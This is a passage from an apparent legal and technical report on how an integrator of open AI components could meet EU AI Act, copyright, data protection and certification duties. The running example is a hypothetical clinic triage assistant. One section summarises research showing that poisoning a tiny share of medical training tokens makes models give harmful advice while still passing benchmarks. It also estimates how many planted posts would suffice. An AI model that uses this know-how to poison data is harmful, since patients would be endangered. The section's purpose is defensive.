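These figures measure only whether information is present, not whether it is useful. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without saying how anyone had tested it. Publishers rarely disclosed whether a model had learned from another model's outputs. A model's download count barely predicted how well its publisher had documented it, though that result holds only among already popular models.

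Model cards tend to leave out what the file for a high-risk system most needs. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 model cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation measures. About 60% described unsuitable uses, and only about 20% mentioned how to interpret the model's outputs. A clinic could therefore often learn how big a model is but not whether its developer considered it unfit for medical advice.

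The information in a model card may also be wrong. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared publishers' reported scores for 500 models with the researchers' own measurements and concluded that documentation was not a reliable guide to performance.

Licences and lineage are worse documented. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In the chains where every part was labelled with a common permissive licence (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause), 95.8% of the models and 96.5% of the datasets lacked the full text of the licence they named. Where a model did come with its licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice, although these licences require it.

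A missing file does not prove that the author meant to withhold permission, and a court might accept the label as enough. Until one does, it is uncertain whether an adapter with only a label counts as openly licensed under Article 25(4).

The same data show how often a model's training data cannot be traced. Jewitt and colleagues collected about 152,000 models, nearly all with at least one "like" from a user, and could link only about 40,000 of them to a training dataset, even when they counted datasets listed for the earlier models each one was derived from. Almost one in five of the dataset names they found did not match any dataset they could identify.

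Engineers have proposed an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components and their origins. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that such lists are hard to produce because the data needed are missing. It also cites evidence of poor version control and of licences that change as a model moves between repositories. Most audits cover only one kind of component or one legal requirement, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026).

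Repository studies also miss parts that are never posted publicly. Of the 19 hobbyists whom Kang and colleagues interviewed, six released their models only in private Discord groups. Those who did record where their models came from often did so to protect themselves or build a reputation. An integrator that asks a hobbyist for documentation may find that none exists.

### Fixing versions and recording origins

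An integrator whose parts come without documentation can freeze the versions, record where each part came from, test the whole system, limit its purpose, replace a part, or give up the use. It should take these steps in order, moving to the next only if the gaps remain too large.

To freeze versions, the integrator saves a copy of every file, turns off automatic updates, and stores a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Test results apply only to the exact combination tested. Replacing or updating the underlying model may also be a substantial modification, as Schnurr explains. But frozen software misses security fixes, so the integrator should run the old and new versions on the same cases before deciding whether to adopt each update.

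For each part, the integrator then records the source, date, version, author's name or pseudonym, licence text and stated ancestors. It saves a copy of the model card, because the author can edit or delete the original. It should write "unknown" rather than guess. It should also ask each author in writing for the missing facts and keep the reply, or a note that none came. This does not satisfy Article 25(4), but it shows a regulator that the integrator tried.

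### Testing the finished assistant

The integrator can use testing to replace some of the missing documents, because it can observe how the assistant behaves without knowing how others made it. Schnurr accepts that a provider can test the final system's performance independently, though information from suppliers helps the provider find the causes of failures.

Suppose the clinic group collects 300 emergencies, plays them to the assistant, and finds that it ranks every one as urgent. The group can then say with 95% confidence that the assistant's miss rate is below about 1%, but not that it never misses an emergency. If the assistant misses a share *p* of all emergencies, the chance of 300 correct rankings in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% at *p* = 1% and lower for higher miss rates.

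The general formula for *n* cases without a miss is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

| Emergencies tested | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 600 | 0 | 0.5% |

If the clinics receive 1,000 emergency calls a year, a 1% bound on the miss rate allows up to ten missed emergencies, and a 0.5% bound allows up to five. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the assistant replaces, so the clinics should first measure how many emergencies their receptionists miss.

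Only emergencies count towards the 300. If one call in 20 is an emergency, the group would need about 6,000 calls to find them. It also needs to test the assistant on non-urgent calls, because an assistant that ranks every call as urgent would never miss an emergency but would be useless.

The calculation is valid only if the test cases are a random sample of the emergencies the assistant will meet. Suppose the group wrote its 300 cases as clear descriptions by fluent speakers. Suppose also that 10% of real emergency callers have slurred speech, a sign of stroke, and that the assistant misses 20% of these callers and no others. The real miss rate is then 10% × 20% = 2%, twice the bound the group calculated. Testing 600 more clear speakers would lower the bound but not the real miss rate.

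The group may not notice the problem even if its test includes some of these callers. If 30 of the 300 callers have slurred speech and the system misses none of them, the bound on the miss rate for those callers alone is 9.5%. Annex IV requires the provider to state accuracy for the specific groups the system is intended for, so the group needs a few hundred emergencies from each kind of caller it cares about. For a firm that sells to many clinics, as in version B, a test on one clinic's callers is weak evidence of accuracy at a clinic with older patients or more languages.

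Several other mistakes make the bound meaningless:

- **Repeated cases.** Ten rewordings of the same 30 stories give far less information than 300 different emergencies.
- **Reused cases.** If the group finds a miss, fixes it and tests again on the same cases, the assistant may have learned only those cases. It needs new ones.
- **Leaked cases.** Cases from a public website may already be in the base model's training data. The integrator cannot check, because nobody documented that data.

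The last problem limits how far testing can replace documents. The clinic group's best source of test data is recordings of its own past calls, which no outside model has seen, matched with the diagnosis each patient later received. The group must leave these recordings out of its fine-tuning. The firm in version B would have to get such recordings from its customers, and the community in version C probably has none.

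Callers also change over time, so the provider has to keep checking the system after launch. The Commission must publish a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses such as triage start to apply. Fixed versions and full logs help with this monitoring because they let the group replay a call that went wrong.

Test results show how the assistant behaves, not whether the data behind it met the Act's standards, so good results do not complete the data governance part of the file.

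### Limiting the purpose, replacing a part or giving up

If the tests don't cover a group of callers, the provider can exclude that group. The assistant might handle only adults who speak the languages in the test set and pass everyone else to a nurse. The provider could also let it move callers up the queue but never down, so that the worst error is a delay for someone else. These limits belong in both the stated purpose and the software, because the risk management rules also cover foreseeable misuse and a busy receptionist will not always check a caller's age. The assistant remains high-risk even with these limits.

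Replacing a part makes sense when it accounts for most of the unknowns. In the triage assistant, that part is probably the adapter. Its author is anonymous, its training data are undocumented, and the integrator could do similar fine-tuning itself on data it can describe. The base model would cost more to replace, but a company that has better documentation or is willing to sign an agreement may offer one that performs as well. After any replacement, the integrator has to test the whole assistant again.

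Sometimes the right decision is not to use the system. A provider cannot honestly sign the declaration of conformity if it cannot collect enough emergency cases for a meaningful test, or cannot complete the data governance section under any reasonable reading of what it requires. The clinic group could still use the same parts for an assistant that only books appointments.

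## Who answers for scraped training data

To complete the data section of its file, the clinic group must ask whether anyone had the right to collect the forum posts. Copyright protects what the patients wrote, and data protection law protects the patients as far as someone could identify them. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to account for the data behind it. None of these laws makes one party responsible for a dataset from beginning to end, so everyone who copies or uses the posts has their own duties.

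Suppose the scraper took posts from several patient forums, put the full texts into one file and uploaded it to a public repository. The integrator downloaded the file and fine-tuned the model on it. The company behind the base model may have trained on the same posts, but nobody outside the company can tell.

| Step | Copyright | Data protection | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper collects and publishes the posts | Needs an exception to copy them and permission to publish them | Needs a legal ground for handling health data | No role of its own, though it may owe help to a high-risk provider |
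| Company trains the base model | Needs an exception or licences, at least for copies made in the EU | Needs a legal ground for any personal data | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
| Integrator fine-tunes the model | Needs an exception for its own copies | Needs a legal ground for the posts and must check the base model | Data governance for the finished system |
| Clinic runs an assistant it bought (version B) | May be at risk if the weights on its machines contain protected text | Must check how others trained the model; needs a legal ground for callers' data | No duty concerning the training data |

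### Copying for text and data mining

A 2019 EU copyright directive allows people to copy works without permission for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data "in order to generate information" such as patterns and trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions do this for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone do it for any purpose if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. For works on the web, an opt-out counts only if machines can read it, for example as an instruction to crawlers in a site's robots.txt file.

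A Hamburg case tested these exceptions. LAION, a German non-profit, gives away a dataset of 5.85 billion entries, each with a link to an image on the web and a description of it. To build the dataset in 2021, LAION downloaded the images and used software to check whether the descriptions matched. One image was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, downloaded from the site of a stock photo agency whose terms barred "automated programs". Kneschke sued and lost, first in the regional court in 2024 and then on appeal in December 2025.

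CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, gives the appeal court's reasons. LAION had copied the photograph, but the court held that comparing an image with its description counted as data mining, so it did not need to decide whether training a model would also count. The agency's ban was written in ordinary language, and Kneschke had not shown that machines could read it in 2021. LAION also counted as a research organisation, although commercial companies can use its dataset. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* calls the exception for research broad and unrestricted.

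The decision is not final. Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported the Federal Court of Justice's hearing on 3 September, and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the ruling. The law firm Freshfields considers the appeal court's reasoning relevant to developers across the EU.

Unlike LAION's dataset, the forum file contains the posts themselves and not just links to them. Both exceptions cover copying but not publication, so the scraper needs the authors' permission to upload the full texts. Putting an open licence on the file does not help, because the scraper cannot license other people's words.

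LAION's research status does not pass to people who use its dataset. A commercial integrator such as the firm in version B has to rely on Article 4, check for rights reservations itself and delete its copies once it no longer needs them for mining. Deleting them conflicts with the usual advice to keep every file, but the firm can keep links, dates and hashes instead.

It also matters when the scraper copied the posts. Software can now interpret a sentence in a site's terms of use, so a ban written there that was ineffective for posts copied in 2021 might be effective for posts copied in 2026. It is also unsettled whether someone has "lawful access" to posts in a file that the scraper had no right to publish. An integrator that checks for reservations, collects posts directly from open forums and records the date is in a stronger position than one that downloads the file.

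### Does training count as mining?

The Court of Justice's first case on generative AI came from Hungary, where the news publisher Like Company sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which was issued on 3 November and does not bind the judges, advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles.

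Szpunar advised the judges to treat the questions as inadmissible but discussed them anyway, partly in provisional terms. He concluded that training involves copying protected works but that the mining exception generally permits it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) confirms that the judges have only begun deliberating. Until they rule, an integrator has a good argument that Article 4 covers fine-tuning on forum posts. If they follow his advice on admissibility, there will still be no binding ruling on that argument.

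The opinion also covers chatbots that fetch web pages while answering, as the triage assistant does when it looks up a symptom. Szpunar would let them report the facts in a press article, but they may infringe the publisher's rights if they bypass a paywall or reuse so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs to read the original. The provider would be responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible measures to prevent it.

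### Can model weights contain copies?

Courts disagree about whether a trained model can itself be an unlawful copy of its training data. The answer matters to integrators who use open weights, because they keep the model on their own machines.

The music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that on 11 November 2025 the regional court found that versions 4 and 4o of ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them, and treated this memorisation as copying. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) interprets the judgment as allowing training under the text and data mining exceptions as long as the model does not memorise the works. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026).

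GEMA won again in the same court on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) notes that the OpenAI appeal was then still pending. The Suno judgment is not final either. According to the law firm Bristows, the court prohibited, among other things, storing the works in Suno's models, offering in Germany a model trained on them, and copying them in the United States for training. If appeal courts uphold the American part of the order, a company could not rely on training its base model outside the EU to avoid liability.

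The High Court in London reached a different result on 4 November 2025 in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claims about training because it had no evidence that any took place in the UK, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability had imported or dealt in an "infringing copy" that it knew, or had reason to believe, was one. The judge decided that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy (quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*).

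Getty received permission to appeal on this point, but the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against a limited finding of trade mark infringement, according to a case note on Mondaq. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

The Munich and London courts applied different laws to different models, so both could be right. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to take a middle position, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if that work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented Stability AI and other defendants in some of these lawsuits. Under the middle position, the answer would vary by work, and an integrator could test only the works it knows about.

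By the Munich court's reasoning, a German clinic that runs open weights containing song lyrics has the lyrics on its own server, even if no caller hears them. None of these courts ruled against someone who had only downloaded a model, and a rights holder has more reason to sue the company that trained it. A clinic that rents a model through an online service avoids this risk because it does not store the weights.

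Courts have so far been reluctant to hold users responsible for a model's output. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Munich court held Suno responsible, not its users, because their prompts were simple and the model largely determined the result. According to another case note on Mondaq, the London judge likewise held Stability responsible for images bearing Getty's watermark because it controlled the training datasets. If the triage assistant recited a patient's post to a caller, the same reasoning would suggest that the integrator is responsible, because it chose the posts.

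### What the AI Act requires for the data

The base model company must still have a copyright policy under Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, as published on the AI Act Service Desk. The policy must cover identifying and respecting machine-readable reservations of rights with state-of-the-art technology. The article does not limit this duty to data the company scraped itself, so it also applies to ready-made datasets. The company does not have to publish the policy.

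The company that released the base model must publish a summary of the training content. Under the European Commission's template, the summary should name large public datasets and the domains that supplied the most scraped content, generally the top tenth. A patient forum is small compared with a newspaper or an encyclopaedia, so an integrator probably could not tell from the summary whether the model had learned from the forum. If the model was released before August 2025, the company may not have published a summary yet.

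The integrator does not have to provide such a summary, because its fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold that would make it a model provider. But as the provider of a high-risk system, it must record under Article 10 where its training data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. For the forum posts, it would have to record that patients wrote them to ask each other for advice.

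The scraper is neither a provider nor a deployer. Osborne points out that under the AI Act's recitals, data count as an "AI component", and open-source developers need only be encouraged to publish data sheets describing their datasets. The exemption that makes this voluntary depends on a valid open licence, which the scraper does not have. Read literally, Article 25(4) would therefore require the scraper to sign an agreement with the clinic group, though a regulator would gain little from enforcing that.

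### Health data in forum posts

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places its main duties on the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The scraper, the model company and the integrator are each controllers of the posts they use. Being a private person does not necessarily exempt the scraper. In 2003 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish parish volunteer whose web page mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that the exemption for personal and household activities did not cover publishing such information to the whole internet, and that the mention of the injury was health data.

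The GDPR forbids the use of health data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent or the person having "manifestly made public" the data. Someone who describes a miscarriage under a pseudonym on a patient forum probably wanted other patients to read it, but may not have meant it for everyone. Removing usernames does not make the posts anonymous if they mention a rare disease and a small town.

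The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, accepted in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024 that a developer can sometimes rely on its legitimate interests to train AI on personal data from the web. The developer must show that the interest is lawful, that training needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh the interest. That balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect and on precautions such as excluding sensitive sites. Legitimate interests alone do not lift the ban on using health data, and the Opinion does not explain how the ban applies to training.

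### When unlawful training affects later use

Suppose the integrator had no legal ground for training on the posts. Under the Opinion, the consequences depend on whether the model still contains personal data and on who uses it:

- **The organisation that trained the model also uses it, as in version A.** The authority decides case by case whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the use. If the clinic group relies on its legitimate interests to use the assistant, the unlawful training counts against it.
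- **Another organisation uses it, as in version B.** The clinic and the firm each answer for their own use of the data. The clinic must make an appropriate check that the firm did not build the model by using personal data unlawfully.
- **Someone makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** The unlawful training then does not affect later use, but the clinics still need a legal ground for handling their callers' data.

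An integrator is also in the second position for the base model and the adapter, since others trained both. In version C, the private person at home can probably rely on the household exemption, but the community members who published the build cannot.

A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting anyone's personal data from it, or of obtaining them through ordinary questions, is insignificant, taking into account all means that someone is reasonably likely to use. It is harder to show that an open-weight model meets this test because attackers can examine the weights and try to extract data as often as they like.

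The integrator can test whether the model memorised posts during fine-tuning by giving it the start of a post and checking whether it completes the rest. If the base model has 50 billion parameters, the integrator's 2×10²¹ FLOP corresponds to about 6.7 billion tokens, or some 33 million posts of 200 tokens each. If the model completes none of 3,000 randomly chosen posts, the integrator can be 95% confident that it has memorised fewer than 0.1% of all the posts, but that could still be nearly 33,000. The integrator should therefore test every post that mentions a name, a place or a rare condition. The test also provides evidence on memorisation for copyright purposes. It does not work for the base model, because the integrator has no list of the texts to try.

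The Board expects anyone using a model that someone else trained to consider where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. The check should be more thorough when the risk is high, as it is for an assistant that deals with callers' health. The provider's declaration of conformity under the AI Act states that the system complies with data protection law, but the Board does not treat this as conclusive. A clinic buying the assistant in version B should therefore ask the firm for the source of the posts, its legal ground for using them and its memorisation tests. If the firm can only name a file by an anonymous uploader, it has in effect admitted that it did not check.

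Authorities can impose fines, restrict the use of a model or, where proportionate, order its developer to delete the training data or the model. The integrator could delete its fine-tuned version and retrain on better data in about six days. If an authority ordered the developer to delete the base model, the integrator would have to start again with another base model.

Later court decisions have not settled these points. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, taking the preliminary view that Meta had a legitimate interest. Meta had told its users beforehand and let them object, but nobody did this for the people who wrote the forum posts. In August 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected another urgent application against AI training on user data. The German lawyer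 Beckmann (2026) reports that the consumer association had waited too long, so the court did not rule on whether the training was lawful.

Public repositories may also have duties. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *Russmedia* that the operator of an online marketplace was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements, and had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. A dataset repository is a different kind of service, but someone is likely to argue that the ruling applies to one that displays a file called "patient forum posts".

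### Wrong or poisoned posts

Scraped posts may contain bad advice even if everyone had the right to use them. Suppose many of them reassure people that a numb arm comes from sleeping on it, and the fine-tuned assistant learns from them to rank calls about numb arms as non-urgent. A stroke patient harmed by that ranking has no claim under EU product liability law against the scraper or the people who wrote the posts, because information is not a product.

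The Court of Justice applied this rule in 2021 to an Austrian newspaper that printed a herbal remedy for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The recitals of the new Product Liability Directive likewise exclude the content of digital files from product liability.

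Software, however, is a product under the new directive. Once the integrator has trained the assistant on the posts, the bad advice is part of how the software behaves, so the patient can claim that the assistant is defective. That claim is against the assistant's manufacturer, which is the clinic group in version A and the firm in version B. National law may still allow a negligence claim against the scraper, but the patient would have to find the scraper and show that someone who copies public posts owes a duty to callers.

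Someone could also plant false posts, which security researchers call data poisoning. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. The models trained on it were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet scored as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. In the integrator's 6.7 billion tokens, the same share would be 67,000 tokens, or about 330 posts. One person could write that many, though the number needed in fine-tuning may differ because the experiment trained models from scratch.

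Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. The integrator can do this directly with its own posts. If one post in 500 describes possible signs of a stroke, there are about 67,000 to review, which would take a nurse roughly 370 hours at 20 seconds each. The integrator could also leave out the posts about emergencies and train the assistant on clinical guidelines for that part.

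The integrator cannot inspect the training data of the base model or the adapter in this way. It could still find which step introduces an error by replaying the stroke calls at each stage of the model. If the base model already ranks a numb arm as non-urgent, the integrator can correct the behaviour or choose another model, but it cannot find the texts responsible or know what else the model learned from them.

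## What certifiers and open-source foundations can take on

An integrator that cannot inspect the components it uses may want someone else to vouch for them. A certifier can check a system or a company and issue a certificate. A foundation can look after open-source software that many people contribute to.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who carries out the conformity assessment. This sometimes depends on harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request. Where these are missing, the Commission can adopt its own substitute, called common specifications. The Digital Omnibus rewrote part of the article, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains the new wording.

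| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems in Annex III, such as remote identification | The provider may do it alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Every other use in Annex III, including emergency triage, recruitment and education | The provider alone |
| Products under the EU laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, with the AI Act's requirements added to that assessment |
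| Systems covered by both annexes | Whoever the product law requires |

Most systems listed in Annex III therefore reach the market after an assessment by their own provider. Lawmakers limited outside assessment at first because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with AI, according to a recital of the Act.

Some product laws, such as those for toys, let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards do without an outside assessor. The Omnibus keeps that option for products that contain high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's technical requirements.

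### Two routes for the triage assistant

If the triage assistant is not a medical device, its provider carries out the conformity assessment itself under Annex VI of the AI Act. The provider confirms that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks the technical documentation against the high-risk requirements, and verifies that the assistant's development and planned monitoring match that documentation. It then signs the declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. In version A, nobody outside the clinic group has to review the assistant before it takes its first call. The group could still ask a clinician who had no part in building it to run the tests.

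If the assistant is a medical device, EU medical device law puts it in class IIa or higher because it informs diagnosis or treatment. Software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm belongs in class III, and a missed stroke can cause either. Guidance might support a lower class than III, but the assistant would still need a notified body to assess it.

The Omnibus settled that when a system is both a medical device and an emergency triage system, the provider follows the medical device procedure. The notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure. MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025) gives manufacturers non-binding answers from national medical device authorities on how the AI Act and medical device law work together.

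The notified body can examine the system more closely than the clinic group may expect. Annex VII of the AI Act lets it demand access to the training, validation and testing data, run its own tests and, if nothing else suffices, ask for the trained model. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. BSI (2026), a British certifier, asked lawmakers to restore the provisions that let notified bodies examine the data, and the final text includes them.

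The integrator could supply the trained triage model, but not the base model's training data. A notified body that applied the data rules to the whole model could refuse the certificate, and the integrator could not retrain the base model to meet those rules. The firm in version B should ask a notified body how it treats pre-trained models before paying for a review.

Version A may not need a notified body. Medical device law lets a health institution make devices for its own patients without one, on several conditions. The institution may not produce on an industrial scale or transfer the device to another legal entity, and it must explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A clinic group made up of several companies might fail the condition on transfers. If the group qualifies, it has no medical device procedure to follow, and the Omnibus does not address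 this case. The sensible reading is that the group itself then checks the assistant under Annex VI.

### One published standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed that deadline and the next one, August 2025. The first standard, EN 18286, sets requirements for a provider's quality management system. Their notice *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it part of a broader suite that is still to come.

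According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard has legal effect only after the Commission has checked that it reflects the Act accurately and referred to it in the EU's Official Journal. EN 18286 completed this process in autumn, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists it as applying from 14 October 2026.

EN 18286 helps the firm in version B with quality management under Article 17, but not with data governance, human oversight or accuracy, whose standards are still in development. It also does not let providers of biometric systems avoid a notified body, because that option depends on standards for the technical requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

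The process has drawn criticism for its secrecy as well as its delays. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. This matters to integrators because large suppliers, if they write most of the standards, may assume that the provider made every part or has a contract for it.

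### Who may act as a notified body

Under the AI Act, only an organisation that a state has verified and reported to the Commission may carry out outside assessments, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification*. The state must first name an authority to do the verifying. By 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine member states had named both that authority and a market surveillance authority, 12 had partly done so, and six had named neither.

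RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes Marco Caproni of the certifier TÜV SÜD as saying that it was training staff while it waited for states to name the authorities it would deal with. BriefGlance's *EU's AI Watchdog* describes another certifier, DEKRA, as the first body accredited to audit high-risk biometric systems. Accreditation confirms technical competence and normally precedes designation by a state, so DEKRA's accreditation is weak evidence that providers can already obtain a certificate.

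Medical devices start from a better position. *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German industry association BVMed, counted 51 notified bodies for medical devices, almost all authorised to assess medical software. The Omnibus lets such bodies check the AI Act's requirements too, if their existing designation covered certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in regulated products start to apply.

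That may still be too late. Taylor (2025), in *Notified bodies highlight issue that could 'massively hinder' AI regulation*, reported that Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, had warned there would be too few assessors. After lawmakers agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB complained that states had left almost two years largely unused. Its members have a commercial interest in faster designation, but the count of national authorities supports the complaint. The firm in version B should book an assessor before it finishes the assistant.

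### What a certificate changes

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless evidence shows otherwise. A notified body's certificate allows the provider to sell a device that needs outside assessment. Market surveillance authorities must also take certificates from accredited bodies into account. In a claim for compensation, a certificate is evidence that an independent expert examined the system on a certain date and found no breach, but a court can still find the assistant defective.

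By signing the declaration of conformity, the provider assumes responsibility for meeting the high-risk requirements, whether or not a notified body agreed that the system conforms. The Act also lets authorities order changes to a system that meets every requirement if it still endangers people.

A notified body cannot supply the missing documentation either, because it must be independent of the provider and may not take part in designing the systems it assesses. An integrator can hire an expert to reconstruct the adapter's origins, but cannot hire the same one to certify the result.

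### When the integrator replaces a part

A certificate describes the system that the assessor examined. If the integrator swaps the base model for a newer one, the certificate no longer describes the system in use. If the swap is a substantial modification, the system needs a new assessment. Medical device law likewise requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect safety or performance.

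Suppose the company, the adapter's author, the framework's volunteers and the integrator each release a new version every three months. The assistant then gets 16 updates a year, about one every three weeks. If a review takes three months, a version is about four updates behind by the time it is certified. The integrator can run the old version with its known flaws or a new one without a valid assessment.

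The AI Act's exception for changes planned in the first assessment offers a partial solution. The firm in version B could describe in advance which security updates it will install and which tests each must pass. It can plan its own fine-tuning this way, but it cannot predict what a volunteer will change in the framework.

Certificates under the AI Act also expire, after at most five years for regulated products and four for the uses in Annex III. Medical device certificates expire after five years too, but *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Commission wants to replace this limit with periodic reviews in proportion to risk. Such reviews would be more useful than a fixed expiry date for an assistant that changes every few weeks.

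### Voluntary certificates and paid support

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors check whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes, but they do not certify how a model behaves. The firm in version B could be certified and still sell an assistant that ranks strokes as non-urgent, as long as it followed its own procedures. Complying with the standard also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

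The certificate still has some value to an integrator choosing a supplier, because a company that has passed such an audit probably has someone who answers questions about its models. Volunteers are unlikely to pay for an audit of a project they work on as a hobby.

A company that supports open-source software for a fee can take on more. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open models use, disclaims all warranties but lets anyone who redistributes the work sell support, a warranty or an indemnity. The seller must do so on its own responsibility and protect the other contributors from claims that result. This gives the customer a promise from the seller without removing the volunteers' protection.

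Red Hat, which built its business on supporting open-source software, promises to defend customers of its AI products against certain intellectual property claims. Such a promise would help a clinic if a music publisher sued over the weights, but it would do nothing for the stroke patient. An integrator that wants cover for injuries has to ask for it expressly and will probably pay far more, because the support provider would be taking responsibility for medical decisions it cannot see.

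A support company could also solve the documentation problem for some of the parts. It could test a fixed combination of base model and framework, publish the results, send warnings about faults and sign the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires. It still could not describe training data that the model company has kept secret.

### The open-source steward

The Cyber Resilience Act gives the legal role of steward to organisations that support open-source software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for specific open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Software foundations such as Apache and Eclipse are the obvious candidates.

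Under Article 24, a steward has to:

- adopt and document a security policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with market surveillance authorities and give them its documentation on request;
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as far as it takes part in the development, and serious incidents affecting the systems it runs for developers.

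Authorities can order a steward to correct a breach but cannot fine it. This matters to a foundation that depends on donations, because a fine could shut down every project it hosts. A manufacturer that builds the software into a commercial product must still check the open-source components it uses.

Article 25 allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations, under which developers, users or others could have open-source software assessed against some or all of the Act's security requirements. If an assessment of the agent framework cost €40,000 and 400 clinics shared the cost, each would pay €100. But a published attestation benefits everyone who uses the framework, so each clinic has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

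The volunteers behind the framework have no legal entity, so they cannot be a steward. If they moved the project to a foundation, the integrator would have somewhere to send security reports and a written policy for handling them. The steward's duties would not cover the framework's ending every call after ten questions, which can harm a patient but is a design choice that no attacker exploits.

### Would a steward work for open models?

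The AI Act has no role between a model's provider and the host of a copy for an organisation that looks after a model it did not train. Lawmakers could create one. The organisation would keep each version available, maintain the documentation, receive reports of failures and warn users.

Pooling failure reports would be a foundation's most useful task. Suppose the base model makes a dangerous mistake in one call out of 100,000, and 400 clinics each take 20,000 calls a year. A single clinic would see the mistake about once in five years and would probably dismiss it as chance. Together, the clinics would see it about 80 times a year. Nobody currently collects these reports across clinics.

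A steward would also let the anonymous adapter author take part without strangers being able to contact them directly. The foundation could receive complaints, pass them on, and mark the adapter as unmaintained if the author did not reply.

The first objection to such a role is that a model can be harder to repair than ordinary software. A maintainer can often fix a security flaw by changing a few lines of code, and others can inspect the change, while a fault in a model may have no identifiable location. Retraining the base model would take the eight chips from the earlier example about 25 years, so a steward would have to fine-tune the model further to correct the fault. That could introduce new faults, and adapters made for the old weights might no longer work properly.

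The steward would also lack the facts an integrator needs most, because transferring the weights to a foundation does not transfer the company's knowledge of the training data.

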